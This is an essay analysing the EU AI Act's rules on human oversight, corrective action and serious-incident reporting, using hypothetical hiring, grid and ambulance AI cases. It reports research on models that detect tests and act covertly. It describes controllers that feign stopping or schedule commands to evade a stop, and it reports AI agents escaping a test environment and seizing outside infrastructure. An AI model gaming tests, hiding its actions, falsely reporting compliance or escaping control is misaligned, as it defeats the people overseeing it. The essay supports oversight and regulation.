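These calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That was not true of Volkswagen's diesel software, which US regulators exposed in 2015. It detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emissions controls only during those tests. Engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a trained model may also pick up differences between tests and real use.

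*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

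*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that recognising a test affects how models behave. The study trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the o3 model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Adding test awareness to that reasoning reduced covert behaviour, and removing it increased covert behaviour. The study could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

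If a system recognises 90% of the 3,000 stop tests as tests and always obeys in those, only the other 300 are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in use.

These studies examined large language models, and a controller that calculates load from meter readings may have no comparable ability. For simple systems, unrealistic tests are the more likely problem, because engineers may run them on a quiet network, on fresh data or with no other software competing for resources. A provider can address both problems by replaying real operating data and arranging unannounced stops during normal work, if the network company has a safe fallback. It can also count every real stop command issued during use, which takes very little effort.

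### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these broad requirements into specifications that engineers can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, provided that the standard's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity.

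The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards. It asked for separate coverage of human oversight, risk management and robustness, with objectively verifiable criteria and testing methods where applicable. The work ran late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip its formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. CEN and CENELEC then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so objections to a weak override clause might not change the first one.

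The first reference appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October, for EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the standard also addresses measures on risk management and human oversight. But it deals with how a company organises this work, and a well-organised company can still sell a controller with a faulty stop command. At that point, no provider could rely on a harmonised standard for the oversight, risk management or robustness of the system itself.

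The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) follows Article 14(4) closely, with functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing output and for moving to a safe state. It also includes reaction times, tests for automation bias, and situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Providers should check which part of the series a document refers to, because the division into parts has changed. Earlier plans put oversight in Part 1 with logging and transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists transparency as Part 2.

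The draft risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so the grid provider has to choose between one failure in 1,000 stops and one in 10,000. In a white paper on AI standards, Galisai (2026) recommends that general standards define the process and the evidence, and that sector-specific profiles set the thresholds. This makes sense, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a hiring tool could be too high for a power grid. Until such profiles exist, a provider can follow the risk-management standard, set a lax threshold and meet it. An authority that objected would have to argue that the threshold doesn't suit the system's purpose.

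A presumption of conformity would therefore change who has to prove what, but it would not settle how many failures are too many. Whether it helps a provider whose controls have failed also depends on how the final oversight standard defines compliance. If the standard requires an override that takes effect, a tool whose overrides fail gets no presumption. If it requires only that the provider design and test an override in a certain way, the provider keeps the presumption despite the failure, and the authority must rebut it with evidence such as logs and repeat tests. In practice, the standard could largely settle, before any court considers the question, whether oversight has to work or only has to be properly designed.

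### The two cases

The recruitment tool does not conform. It failed to carry out 60 of 400 overrides and gave a false confirmation each time. If the failures were random, the true failure rate would lie between about 12% and 19%, which is above any sensible limit for changes the tool confirms. The tool does not meet Article 14(1), does not give its overseers the abilities required by points (a) and (d) of Article 14(4), and almost certainly does not meet the robustness requirement in Article 15. If the instructions treat a confirmed override as effective, they also breach Article 13. The 60 failures are strong enough evidence to rebut a presumption of conformity.

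The cause could change this verdict only in unusual circumstances. The tool may have worked as it should if the recruiters were editing a list it clearly labelled as archived. But if it confirmed their changes without that label, the interface misled them and the provider remains responsible.

The evidence against the grid controller is weaker because the stop command failed only once, and a documented wind-down or a sophisticated intrusion could still explain the delay. The false "stopped" display counts more heavily against the provider. Even a planned wind-down would not justify it, and if the display never waits for confirmation, it is defective every time. Unless records support an innocent explanation, the controller should be treated as failing Articles 14 and 15. Article 20 applies as soon as the provider has reason to consider the system non-conforming, even if it is not certain.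 The provider has that reason because the controller sent load commands for 11 minutes while it was displayed as stopped.

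## Correcting, suspending or withdrawing the system before harm

In both invented cases, the companies must act even though nobody has yet established that anyone came to harm. The Act's duties to correct a system, stop using it or take it off the market depend on whether the system conforms and on what it could do, so they can apply from the day someone discovers a faulty override.

### What the provider must do

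If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act, Article 20(1) requires the provider to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative. The 2026 amendment left these duties unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 20* shows.

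"Reason to consider" is an objective test. If customers have complained that their overrides fail, the provider has reason to consider the system non-conforming even if nobody at the company has read the complaints.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance, defines withdrawal as a measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure to get a product back from its users. Withdrawing a faulty hiring tool would therefore leave it with every existing customer. The AI Act's definition of recall also covers disabling a system, which suits software better because there is nothing to send back.

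The provider can choose the remedy but must act immediately. A proper repair may take months, so the practical course is to disable or restrict the system at once and repair it afterwards.

The provider's duty to tell a public authority comes from Article 20(2), not Article 20(1). It applies when the system presents a risk and the provider becomes aware of that risk. The provider must then immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem. It must also inform the market surveillance authority, and any notified body that certified the system, of the non-compliance and the corrective action. Because Article 20(2) requires actual awareness, a provider that overlooks obvious signs can breach Article 20(1) before the duty to notify begins.

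Notifying is the safer course for a provider whose system conforms but still presents a risk. The provider could argue that it has nothing to report, because the notice must describe "the nature of the non-compliance". But the paragraph's opening condition mentions only the risk, and an authority can demand action against such a system under Article 82.

### What counts as presenting a risk

Article 79(1), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, uses the test in Article 3(19) of Regulation 2019/1020. A product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or other public interests more than is "reasonable and acceptable", given what the product is for and how people normally or foreseeably use it. Article 3(18) of that regulation defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Neither definition requires harm to have happened. EU law also has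 a stricter category, "serious risk", for dangers that call for rapid intervention by the authorities, but the AI Act does not require the risk to be that great.

Regulation 2019/1020 also protects consumers, the environment and public security, but Article 79(1) covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not mention property either. A grid controller that endangers only transformers therefore does not present a risk under Article 79(1), even though a grid controller can be a safety component because it protects property, and serious damage to property can be a serious incident. In practice, a provider can rarely conclude that only property is at risk, because a burnt-out transformer can endanger health by cutting the power to someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

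The Act does not settle whether losing a working override or stop command is enough by itself, but there is a good argument that it is. Article 14 requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to the same three interests. In its risk assessment, a provider will usually count the stop command among the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the command doesn't work, the risk is higher than the level the provider accepted.

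On the other hand, if every oversight failure presented a risk, the separate trigger in Article 20(2) would be pointless for such failures. Under Article 3(19), whether a product presents a risk also depends on how much harm it could do in its intended use. If recruiters read every application in full and use a ranking only to decide which to read first, a broken override changes little more than the reading order.

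The better view is that loss of control presents a risk only when the system performs a task in which an uncorrected error could injure someone or violate their rights. Suppose 500 control rooms use the grid controller and each needs to stop it in an emergency once every two years, for a total of 250 emergencies a year. If the stop command fails once in 10,000 times, it will fail in an emergency about once every 40 years. If it fails once in 20 times, it will fail in 12 or 13 emergencies a year, even though the controller's everyday performance is the same. Whether a failed stop hurts anyone depends on what the controller does while it is still running and how quickly staff can cut it off by hand.

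High-risk systems will usually meet this condition, because the Act classifies them as high-risk because of the harm their tasks can do. A provider that claims its system presents no risk despite a broken override should be able to name another safeguard that prevents the harm.

### The deployer's duty to suspend

Deployers have less choice than providers. Under Article 26(5) (European Commission, *Article 26*), if a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in the system presenting a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use. The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold, and the duty to suspend is not qualified by "as appropriate". This is reasonable, since a deployer usually can't repair the system but can stop using it.

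The duty covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the risk arises only because the deployer ignores them, the deployer is already in breach of Article 26(1) and should change how it uses the system.

Article 26(5) makes no exception for systems that are dangerous to switch off. If a network company disconnects its overload protection on a winter evening, it could cause the outage it is trying to prevent. A sensible reading of "suspend" allows time for an orderly handover to manual control, but not weeks of continued use because manual control is expensive. The Act doesn't specify when the deployer may start using the system again. Presumably it may do so once it no longer has reason to expect a risk. To establish that, it should ask the provider for test results, because a message that the problem is fixed is weak evidence.

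### What the authority can do

If an authority has sufficient reason to consider that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with all the Act's requirements. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights.

If the authority finds non-compliance, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority or product law sets a shorter period. Three weeks may be enough to repair a confirmation message but is unlikely to be enough to retrain a grid controller and test it properly, so the controller's provider would probably have to disable or restrict it first. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, so a slow evaluation could leave a dangerous system in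 use for much longer than three weeks.

The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it does not do enough in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. The authority must also notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must ensure appropriate restrictions there too.

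Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority must require measures that remove the risk, within a period it may set, and the 15-day limit does not apply. The authority must also immediately inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified. If a court adopted the design reading of Article 14, a system with a well-designed stop command that fails in use could conform to the Act, but the authority could still order the provider to deal with the danger.

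The European Commission's *Article 82* also covers risks to "other aspects of public interest protection", which could include the environment. However, an authority can use Article 82 only after an evaluation under Article 79, which requires a suspected risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Environmental damage therefore seems to be grounds for an order but not for the evaluation that must come before it.

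As of December 2026, Articles 20 and 26 do not yet bind anyone, while Articles 79 and 82 already apply. However, a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text suggests that the Article 79 procedure covers only high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules. If the Commission is right that no system counts as high-risk yet, the procedure would not cover hiring tools and grid controllers for now. A recital cannot override the wording of an article, so an authority could still open an evaluation today, but the provider would have an argument against it. Article 82 is even less useful for now because its own text covers only high-risk systems.

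### Choosing a remedy and testing it

A provider often has to act before it knows why the system failed. Disabling the system, restricting it or adding an independent stop can work whatever the cause. Retraining or replacing the model makes sense only if investigators have traced the fault to the model. The last column of the table shows whether each change is likely to be a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment.

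| Remedy | What would show that it worked | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the system | Outside records show no further commands or rankings from it | No, while it stays off |
| Restricting its functions | Testers fail to use the blocked function by any route | Usually not, if the purpose stays the same and oversight is no weaker |
| Adding an independent stop | It cuts off a controller that is still sending commands, including near overload | Possibly, if the provider builds it into the product without having planned it |
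| Retraining the model | Failures become rare in realistic conditions and on measures that the training did not use | Probably, unless planned in advance |
| Replacing the model | The new system passes the full set of tests, because the old results no longer apply | Almost certainly, unless planned in advance |

Restrictions work best when they are enforced outside the model. If the grid provider removes the controller's permission to send load commands, the controller can still recommend changes for an operator to approve. An instruction not to send commands would depend on the model obeying it, which the incident has put in doubt.

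An independent stop is valuable only if it doesn't share a cause of failure with the stop it backs up. Say the software stop fails once in 20 times and a separate switch fails once in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 20,000 times. But if both depend on a network connection that is down once in 500 times, the joint failure rate can't fall below one in 500, however good the switch is. The test should therefore include a lost connection and a power failure.

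Showing that a repair improved the system takes much less evidence than showing that the system is now good enough. If a repair to the recruitment tool changed nothing and overrides still succeeded 85% of the time, 20 overrides would all succeed only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04), so 20 successes with no failures are fair evidence of an improvement. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes with no failures.

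This approach doesn't work for the grid controller, which has failed only once. Even if it passes 20 stop tests after the repair, it might well have passed the same tests before the repair. The engineers should first try to reproduce the failure on a copy of the old version, using the data from that afternoon. If the old version fails repeatedly under those conditions and the repaired one does not, they have good evidence that the repair worked. If they can't reproduce the failure, they can't show that they have removed its cause, and an independent stop becomes more important.

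### When retraining hides the cause

Retraining can act only on what the engineers measure, because it works by rewarding a model for some results and penalising it for others. Suppose they penalise the grid controller for every load command it sends after a stop command. The controller might learn to stop, or it might learn to schedule load changes in advance whenever a line nears overload, so that they take effect after it has stopped. Both solutions score equally well. In the second, the engineers no longer see commands sent after a stop, but operators still can't control the load.

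In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, covert actions fell after training, but the models' awareness of being tested may explain part of the fall. To that extent, the tendency to act covertly would have survived the training and could return in ordinary use. Even a controller that cannot recognise a test can learn to satisfy a measure without solving the underlying problem.

One safeguard is to judge the retrained system by a measure that was not used in training. The engineers could train the controller on its command log, then check the result against the power flows that substations record. If the log improves but the flows do not, retraining has removed evidence of the problem without fixing its cause. The engineers should also keep an intact copy of the old model for comparison. After a serious incident, Article 73 limits what they may alter before informing the authorities.

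Retraining a system can also cause problems in other systems that use its output. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital where one supplier recalibrates a model that scores surgical risk. A ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, so it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The grid provider would therefore need to test any software that relies on the controller's output.

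### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the essential requirements or change its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using it. For hiring tools and grid controllers, the European Commission's *Article 43* leaves that assessment to the provider.

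A successful repair of a broken override affects compliance, so a literal reading of the definition would make almost every unplanned repair of this kind a substantial modification. Recital 128 is even broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

By contrast, the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product law, treats a changed product as new only if, among other conditions, the change alters the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk, as Schnurr explains. It also allows companies to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under that approach, repairing the override so that it works as the provider originally described is maintenance, because the repair lowers the risk and adds no new hazard. A change that makes the earlier test results unreliable,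 such as a new model, needs a fresh assessment, but the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change leaves unaffected.

The provider saves little work by classifying the repair as maintenance. It still has to correct its tests and documentation, because in the original assessment it approved an override that did not work.

Schnurr recommends that the AI Office's forthcoming guidelines exclude routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, so that providers do not put off improvements for fear of a new assessment. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The argument is still good for safety repairs, where delay can be dangerous. However, a provider could rebuild a system through a series of small patches and describe each one as maintenance.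 Schnurr therefore suggests a periodic check on whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification.

Providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning ahead. If the grid provider assesses a recommendation-only mode and a separate cut-off switch before the first sale, it can activate either one later without making an unforeseen change. Under a similar rule in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

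### The two cases

The recruitment software company must act as soon as it learns of the 60 failed overrides. Hiding the ranking and showing the applicants in a neutral order is better than switching off the override function, which would end the false messages but leave recruiters with no override. The company must also inform its other customers, whose systems may have the same fault. If the only problem is that the confirmation message appears too early, making it wait for the database counts as maintenance. If the model overwrites the recruiters' changes, the company may have to separate the model from the final ranking, a change in software architecture that probably requires a new assessment.

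The tool probably presents a risk to fundamental rights. Recruiters may have been correcting a ranking that penalised parents for career breaks. If so, the failed overrides left possible discrimination in place. Nobody yet knows why the recruiters made those 60 changes, but reason to consider that the tool may present a risk is enough for the retail chain to act. It should stop using the tool and inform the software company and the authority. Once the company knows of the risk, Article 20(2) requires it to investigate and notify the authority too. Article 20 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the 60 applicants, so the chain should look for them itself.

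The grid provider should immediately warn every customer that the "stopped" display may be false and that operators should use the manual cut-off. The network company should move the affected lines to manual control in an orderly way and then suspend the controller. Both should notify the authority, because a controller that ignores a stop command near overload could cause an outage that endangers people's health. The controller could still be used in a recommendation-only mode during the investigation if operators can check its advice.

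A separate switch between the controller and the substations is the best lasting safeguard, whether the fault lies in the display, a queue of commands or the model. Installing the switch on the network company's own equipment probably does not modify the AI system, but rewriting the controller's software may be a substantial modification, which would make the company the provider under Article 25.

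## Deciding whether it is a serious incident: harm and causation

The grid provider has to warn the authority that its controller is dangerous. Whether it must also file a serious-incident report under Article 73 depends on what the controller has already caused. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

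- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) disruption, both serious and irreversible, to the running or management of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU-law obligations that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The European Union's 2026 amendment did not change the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act doesn't explain how bad a "serious" harm has to be, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. The Commission's guidance was due by 2 August 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the draft's thresholds are still proposals.

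### An incident or malfunctioning

Behaviour that undermines oversight easily meets this part of the definition. The Act does not define "incident", and the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* advises against strictly separating incidents from malfunctions. Its examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime. If temporary downtime qualifies, a stop command that fails for 11 minutes does too.

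The only difficult case is a system that misleads people because its provider designed it to. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so a deliberately false display may not qualify, because it performs as planned. It would still be a malfunction if it fell short of the technical documentation. It probably would, since a provider is unlikely to have written there that the display shows "stopped" regardless of what the controller is doing.

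Since almost any fault can pass this test, the harm and the causal link decide whether the provider has to report.

### How serious the harm must be

The table applies the draft's thresholds to events that a faulty grid controller could cause. It leaves out point (c), which raises separate questions.

| Harm | What the draft counts | Would probably qualify | Would probably not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
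| Health | Life-threatening illness or injury, impairment of the body (even temporary), a hospital stay, treatment to prevent such injury or impairment, disabling chronic or psychological disease | An outage stops a home ventilator and its user spends a night in hospital | An outage frightens people who need no treatment |
| Critical infrastructure | A threat to life, destruction of key infrastructure, or disruption of social and economic activity, if it is also irreversible | An overload destroys a substation that takes years to replace | A city loses power for a day |
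| Property | Damage that makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | A transformer burns out | A transformer needs repairs but keeps working |
| Environment | Contamination or damage to ecosystems, judged by its extent, duration and reversibility | Transformer oil pollutes groundwater for years | Crews clean up a small spill the same day |

The health threshold is the easiest to reach. The draft counts medical treatment that prevents a life-threatening injury, so it covers some events that most people would call near misses. If an ambulance crew reaches the ventilator user in time and treatment prevents lasting damage, the need for that treatment still counts as serious harm.

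Point (b) is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft lists signs of irreversibility, including the need to rebuild physical infrastructure, the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct, and the permanent loss of a substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. Most blackouts end with the same equipment running again. When nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the supply returned within about a day. If an AI system had caused that blackout, any resulting deaths would have counted under point (a), but the blackout itself would probably not have met point (b).

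A late change of wording makes it slightly easier to treat loss of control as a serious incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reproduces the definition that Parliament adopted in March 2024, which referred to disruption of the "management and operation" of infrastructure. The final Act uses "management or operation", so disrupting either one is enough. Operators who cannot stop an AI system that controls a power grid have lost part of their management of the grid, even if every customer still has power. But the disruption must still be serious and irreversible, and this kind usually ends when someone disconnects the system.

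For property, the 5% figure is only a minimum. If a transformer cost €2 million, a €300,000 repair is well above the €100,000 minimum, but the main question under the draft is whether the transformer can still serve its purpose. A power surge that ruins a €1,000 freezer meets both tests, but a footnote in the draft says that seriousness should generally also reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. One ruined freezer is therefore probably not enough, though a thousand might be.

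### Near misses and the words that disappeared

A near miss is an event that could have caused one of the listed harms but did not. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. "Might have led" would have covered near misses, and "might lead" would have covered dangers that still exist. The adopted Act covers only an incident that "leads to" a listed harm.

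In the grid case, the controller ignores a stop command for 11 minutes. That might have destroyed equipment or cut the power to someone's ventilator, so the provider would very probably have had to report it under the 2021 wording. The adopted wording does not count harm that only might have happened.

It is unclear why lawmakers dropped the broader words. The cover note to a 2021 compromise text from the Council of the EU lists several changed definitions and a new one for critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention serious incidents. One plausible reason, though inferred rather than recorded, is that lawmakers wanted to limit the number of reports. In its draft, the Commission argues for a narrow reading of point (c) because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them, and this concern applies even more strongly to near misses.

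Near misses don't count as serious incidents, because the Act requires that an incident "leads to" harm. Lawmakers could have written a broader rule, as they did in EU medical-device law, which still covers incidents that "might have led" to harm. A lawyer could argue for including near misses because the draft describes Article 73 as an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns" and notes that other EU laws often define incidents by their actual or potential consequences. These points don't outweigh the Act's wording. A report made after one person is harmed can still be early enough to protect others, and definitions in other laws don't change what this Act requires.

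A better argument rests on Article 73(3), which sets a deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement". The Act defines this as a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. "Likely to harm" would cover some dangers before anyone is hurt. The draft's introduction seems to support this reading, since it states that Article 73 applies to serious incidents and widespread infringements. But the draft later explains that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. That fits Article 73(1), which creates the duty to report and mentions only serious incidents.

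The OECD paper has a separate category for events the Act leaves out. Perset and Aranda call an event that causes actual harm an "AI incident" and one that could plausibly cause harm an "AI hazard", which includes near misses. A failed stop command on a power grid would be a "serious AI hazard" if it could plausibly lead to a death. The Commission's draft guidance aims to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, but it cannot add a category that the Act lacks.

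Companies sometimes report incidents even when it is doubtful that they have to. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI sent the Commission a serious-incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody had died, infrastructure had kept running, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission had named the provision that required the report. Hennis runs a training and consultancy business, and his doubts about whether the incident met the threshold are one commentator's reading of the published facts. In a more serious event in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that event reportable, but warn that future incidents may not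 be.

Voluntary reports are a weak substitute for mandatory ones, because a provider can decide case by case what to tell the authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that although several jurisdictions already require incident reports, the public learned of recent misbehaviour by AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. Those cases concern the most advanced general-purpose models, and fewer researchers would probably look for a hidden fault in a hiring tool.

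### What counts as causing harm

When harm has occurred, the provider must determine whether the incident or malfunction led to it. Under the draft's "but for" test, a malfunction is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would probably not have occurred without the malfunction.

The cause can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. As both examples show, a human decision between the system's output and the harm doesn't break the causal chain.

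This test is difficult to apply when the malfunction hides errors from the people who are supposed to catch them. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI tool to rank emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under Annex III. The tool is not a medical device, since those have their own rules for reporting harm to health. It should send a call to a nurse for review when its ranking is uncertain. After an update, it reports high confidence even in uncertain rankings, so the nurses never see those calls. The tool ranks a stroke patient's call as non-urgent, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient can no longer use one arm.

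The permanent impairment is serious harm to health. To find out whether the false confidence caused it, the provider has to ask what would have happened if a nurse had reviewed the call. If nurses normally catch 70% of such errors, a nurse would probably have caught this one, so the false confidence probably caused the harm. If they catch only 30%, a nurse would probably have missed it anyway.

Catching the error is not always enough, because the ambulance must also arrive in time to help. If *c* is the chance that a nurse catches the error and *t* is the chance that a prompt ambulance then prevents the impairment, the chance that hiding the error made the difference is

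*c* × *t*

With *c* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.9, *c* × *t* is 63%, so the false confidence is a probable cause. With *t* = 0.6, it is only 42%, even though the nurses perform equally well.

Oddly, the weaker the human oversight, the harder it is under this test to show that defeating it caused harm. An ambulance service that gives its nurses ten seconds per call will have a low catch rate, so a tool that bypasses those nurses will rarely count as the probable cause of an injury. The tool can also lower the catch rate itself. If the nurses have learned to approve everything after months of confident and mostly correct rankings, bypassing them changes little.

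Three things limit this problem. First, the wrong ranking is also a malfunction, since the draft lists misclassifications as an example. If a correct ranking would probably have prevented the impairment, the provider must report the injury whatever the nurses' catch rate. But the provider may then report only an ordinary ranking error and leave out the false confidence, which is more dangerous because it affects every call the tool is unsure about. If the original mistake was not the tool's, the low catch rate could mean that no report is made. For example, a call handler might have typed the wrong symptoms, and the tool might have hidden the inconsistency from the nurses.

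Second, the provider may not need to show that the false confidence more likely than not caused the harm. Under Article 73(2), a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough. A 30% chance that a nurse would have prevented a permanent injury could well be a reasonable likelihood. The draft uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as if they were the same standard. The final guidance should choose one, and the lower standard fits the Act's wording better.

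Third, a persistent fault usually affects more than one person. If the nurses' chance of preventing each injury is 30% and the cases are independent, the chance that hiding the errors made a difference to at least one of *n* injured patients is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

The probability that the false confidence injured at least one patient is 51% for two patients and 97% for ten. A provider that assesses ten patients separately would conclude in each case that the false confidence was probably not the cause, although it almost certainly injured someone. The draft's phrase "in its concrete form" encourages that separate assessment. But the Act requires only that a malfunction lead to serious harm to a person's health, so a provider shouldn't need to know which of the ten patients was injured by it.

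The provider also needs a reliable figure for the catch rate, which the tool's own records may not supply if the tool has been hiding errors. The ambulance service can estimate the rate by mixing known errors into the nurses' normal workload. If the nurses catch 27 out of 50, the estimate is 54%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 68%. Even a careful experiment can therefore leave it unclear whether the true rate is above or below 50%, which is another reason to prefer the "reasonable likelihood" standard.

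### Operators who believe a false display

A provider might use the draft's exclusion of user errors to blame its own customers. Under the draft, a system counts as causing an incident only if people were using it for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. If an outage had followed in the grid case, the provider could have argued that the operator caused it by trusting the display and not using the manual cut-off sooner.

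That argument should fail, because the provider expects operators to rely on a status display. Even excessive reliance is not unexpected, since Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. The draft also counts the harm to the patient in its physician example, which it could not do if believing a wrong output were an excluded user error. The provider's reading would also reward deception, since the operator's mistake would excuse a false display more completely the more convincing it was.

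A provider could reply that the Commission meant to exclude mistakes caused by a bad interface. Medical-device law expressly counts "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident, and the draft quotes that definition in a footnote but leaves such errors out of its own account of malfunctions. That omission is weak evidence of the Commission's intent. One sentence in the final guidance, stating that an error the system induced is not a user error, would remove the doubt.

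The case is harder if the operator had good reason to distrust the display. Meters in the same control room might have shown the load still shifting, and the written procedure might have required staff to check them after every stop command. The outage might then have two causes under the "but for" test, because either a working stop or a check of the meters would have prevented it. The draft does not explain whether an incident is "due to" a user error when the system's failure was also necessary for the harm. A reasonable answer is to rely on the word "unexpected". A tired operator who trusts the screen and skips the meters is making a foreseeable mistake, so the provider should still report the incident. Disconnecting the alarm to get some sleep is probably not a foreseeable mistake.

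The exclusion for user errors appears only in the draft. Article 3(49) covers any malfunctioning that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm and makes no such exception, so a provider that relies on the exclusion to justify not reporting risks having a court ignore it.

### The grid case

On the facts known so far, the grid controller's malfunction is not a serious incident under points (a), (b) or (d). Nobody has reported an injury or damaged equipment, and no outage followed. The operators could not manage the controller properly for 11 minutes, which is arguably a disruption of the "management" of critical infrastructure, but the disruption ended as soon as someone cut the controller off.

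The companies should check that there really was no harm. Overheating can shorten the life of a transformer's insulation without visible damage, so engineers should inspect the equipment that carried the extra load. The network company should also ask the customers whose supply the controller reduced during those 11 minutes whether they had any losses. A cold store, for example, may not have discovered spoiled stock until the next morning.

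A small change in the facts could change whether the failure counts as a serious incident. Suppose a power line overloaded and tripped eight minutes after the failed stop command, and the outage put a ventilator user in hospital. If operators can normally rebalance the load by hand within five minutes, a working stop command would probably have prevented the outage, and the failure would be a serious incident under point (a). If a falling tree had brought the line down instead, the outage would have happened anyway, and the failed stop would not have caused it.

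Even then, the draft would not require the provider to report the injury under the AI Act. Article 73(9) limits reporting to incidents under point (c) for some Annex III systems that other EU reporting laws already cover. The draft applies this limit to every Annex III critical-infrastructure system, because infrastructure operators must report under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive and its cybersecurity directive, NIS2. But in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the limit applies only if the AI system's provider is subject to equivalent duties. In the grid case, the directives bind the network company but may not bind the software company that made the controller.

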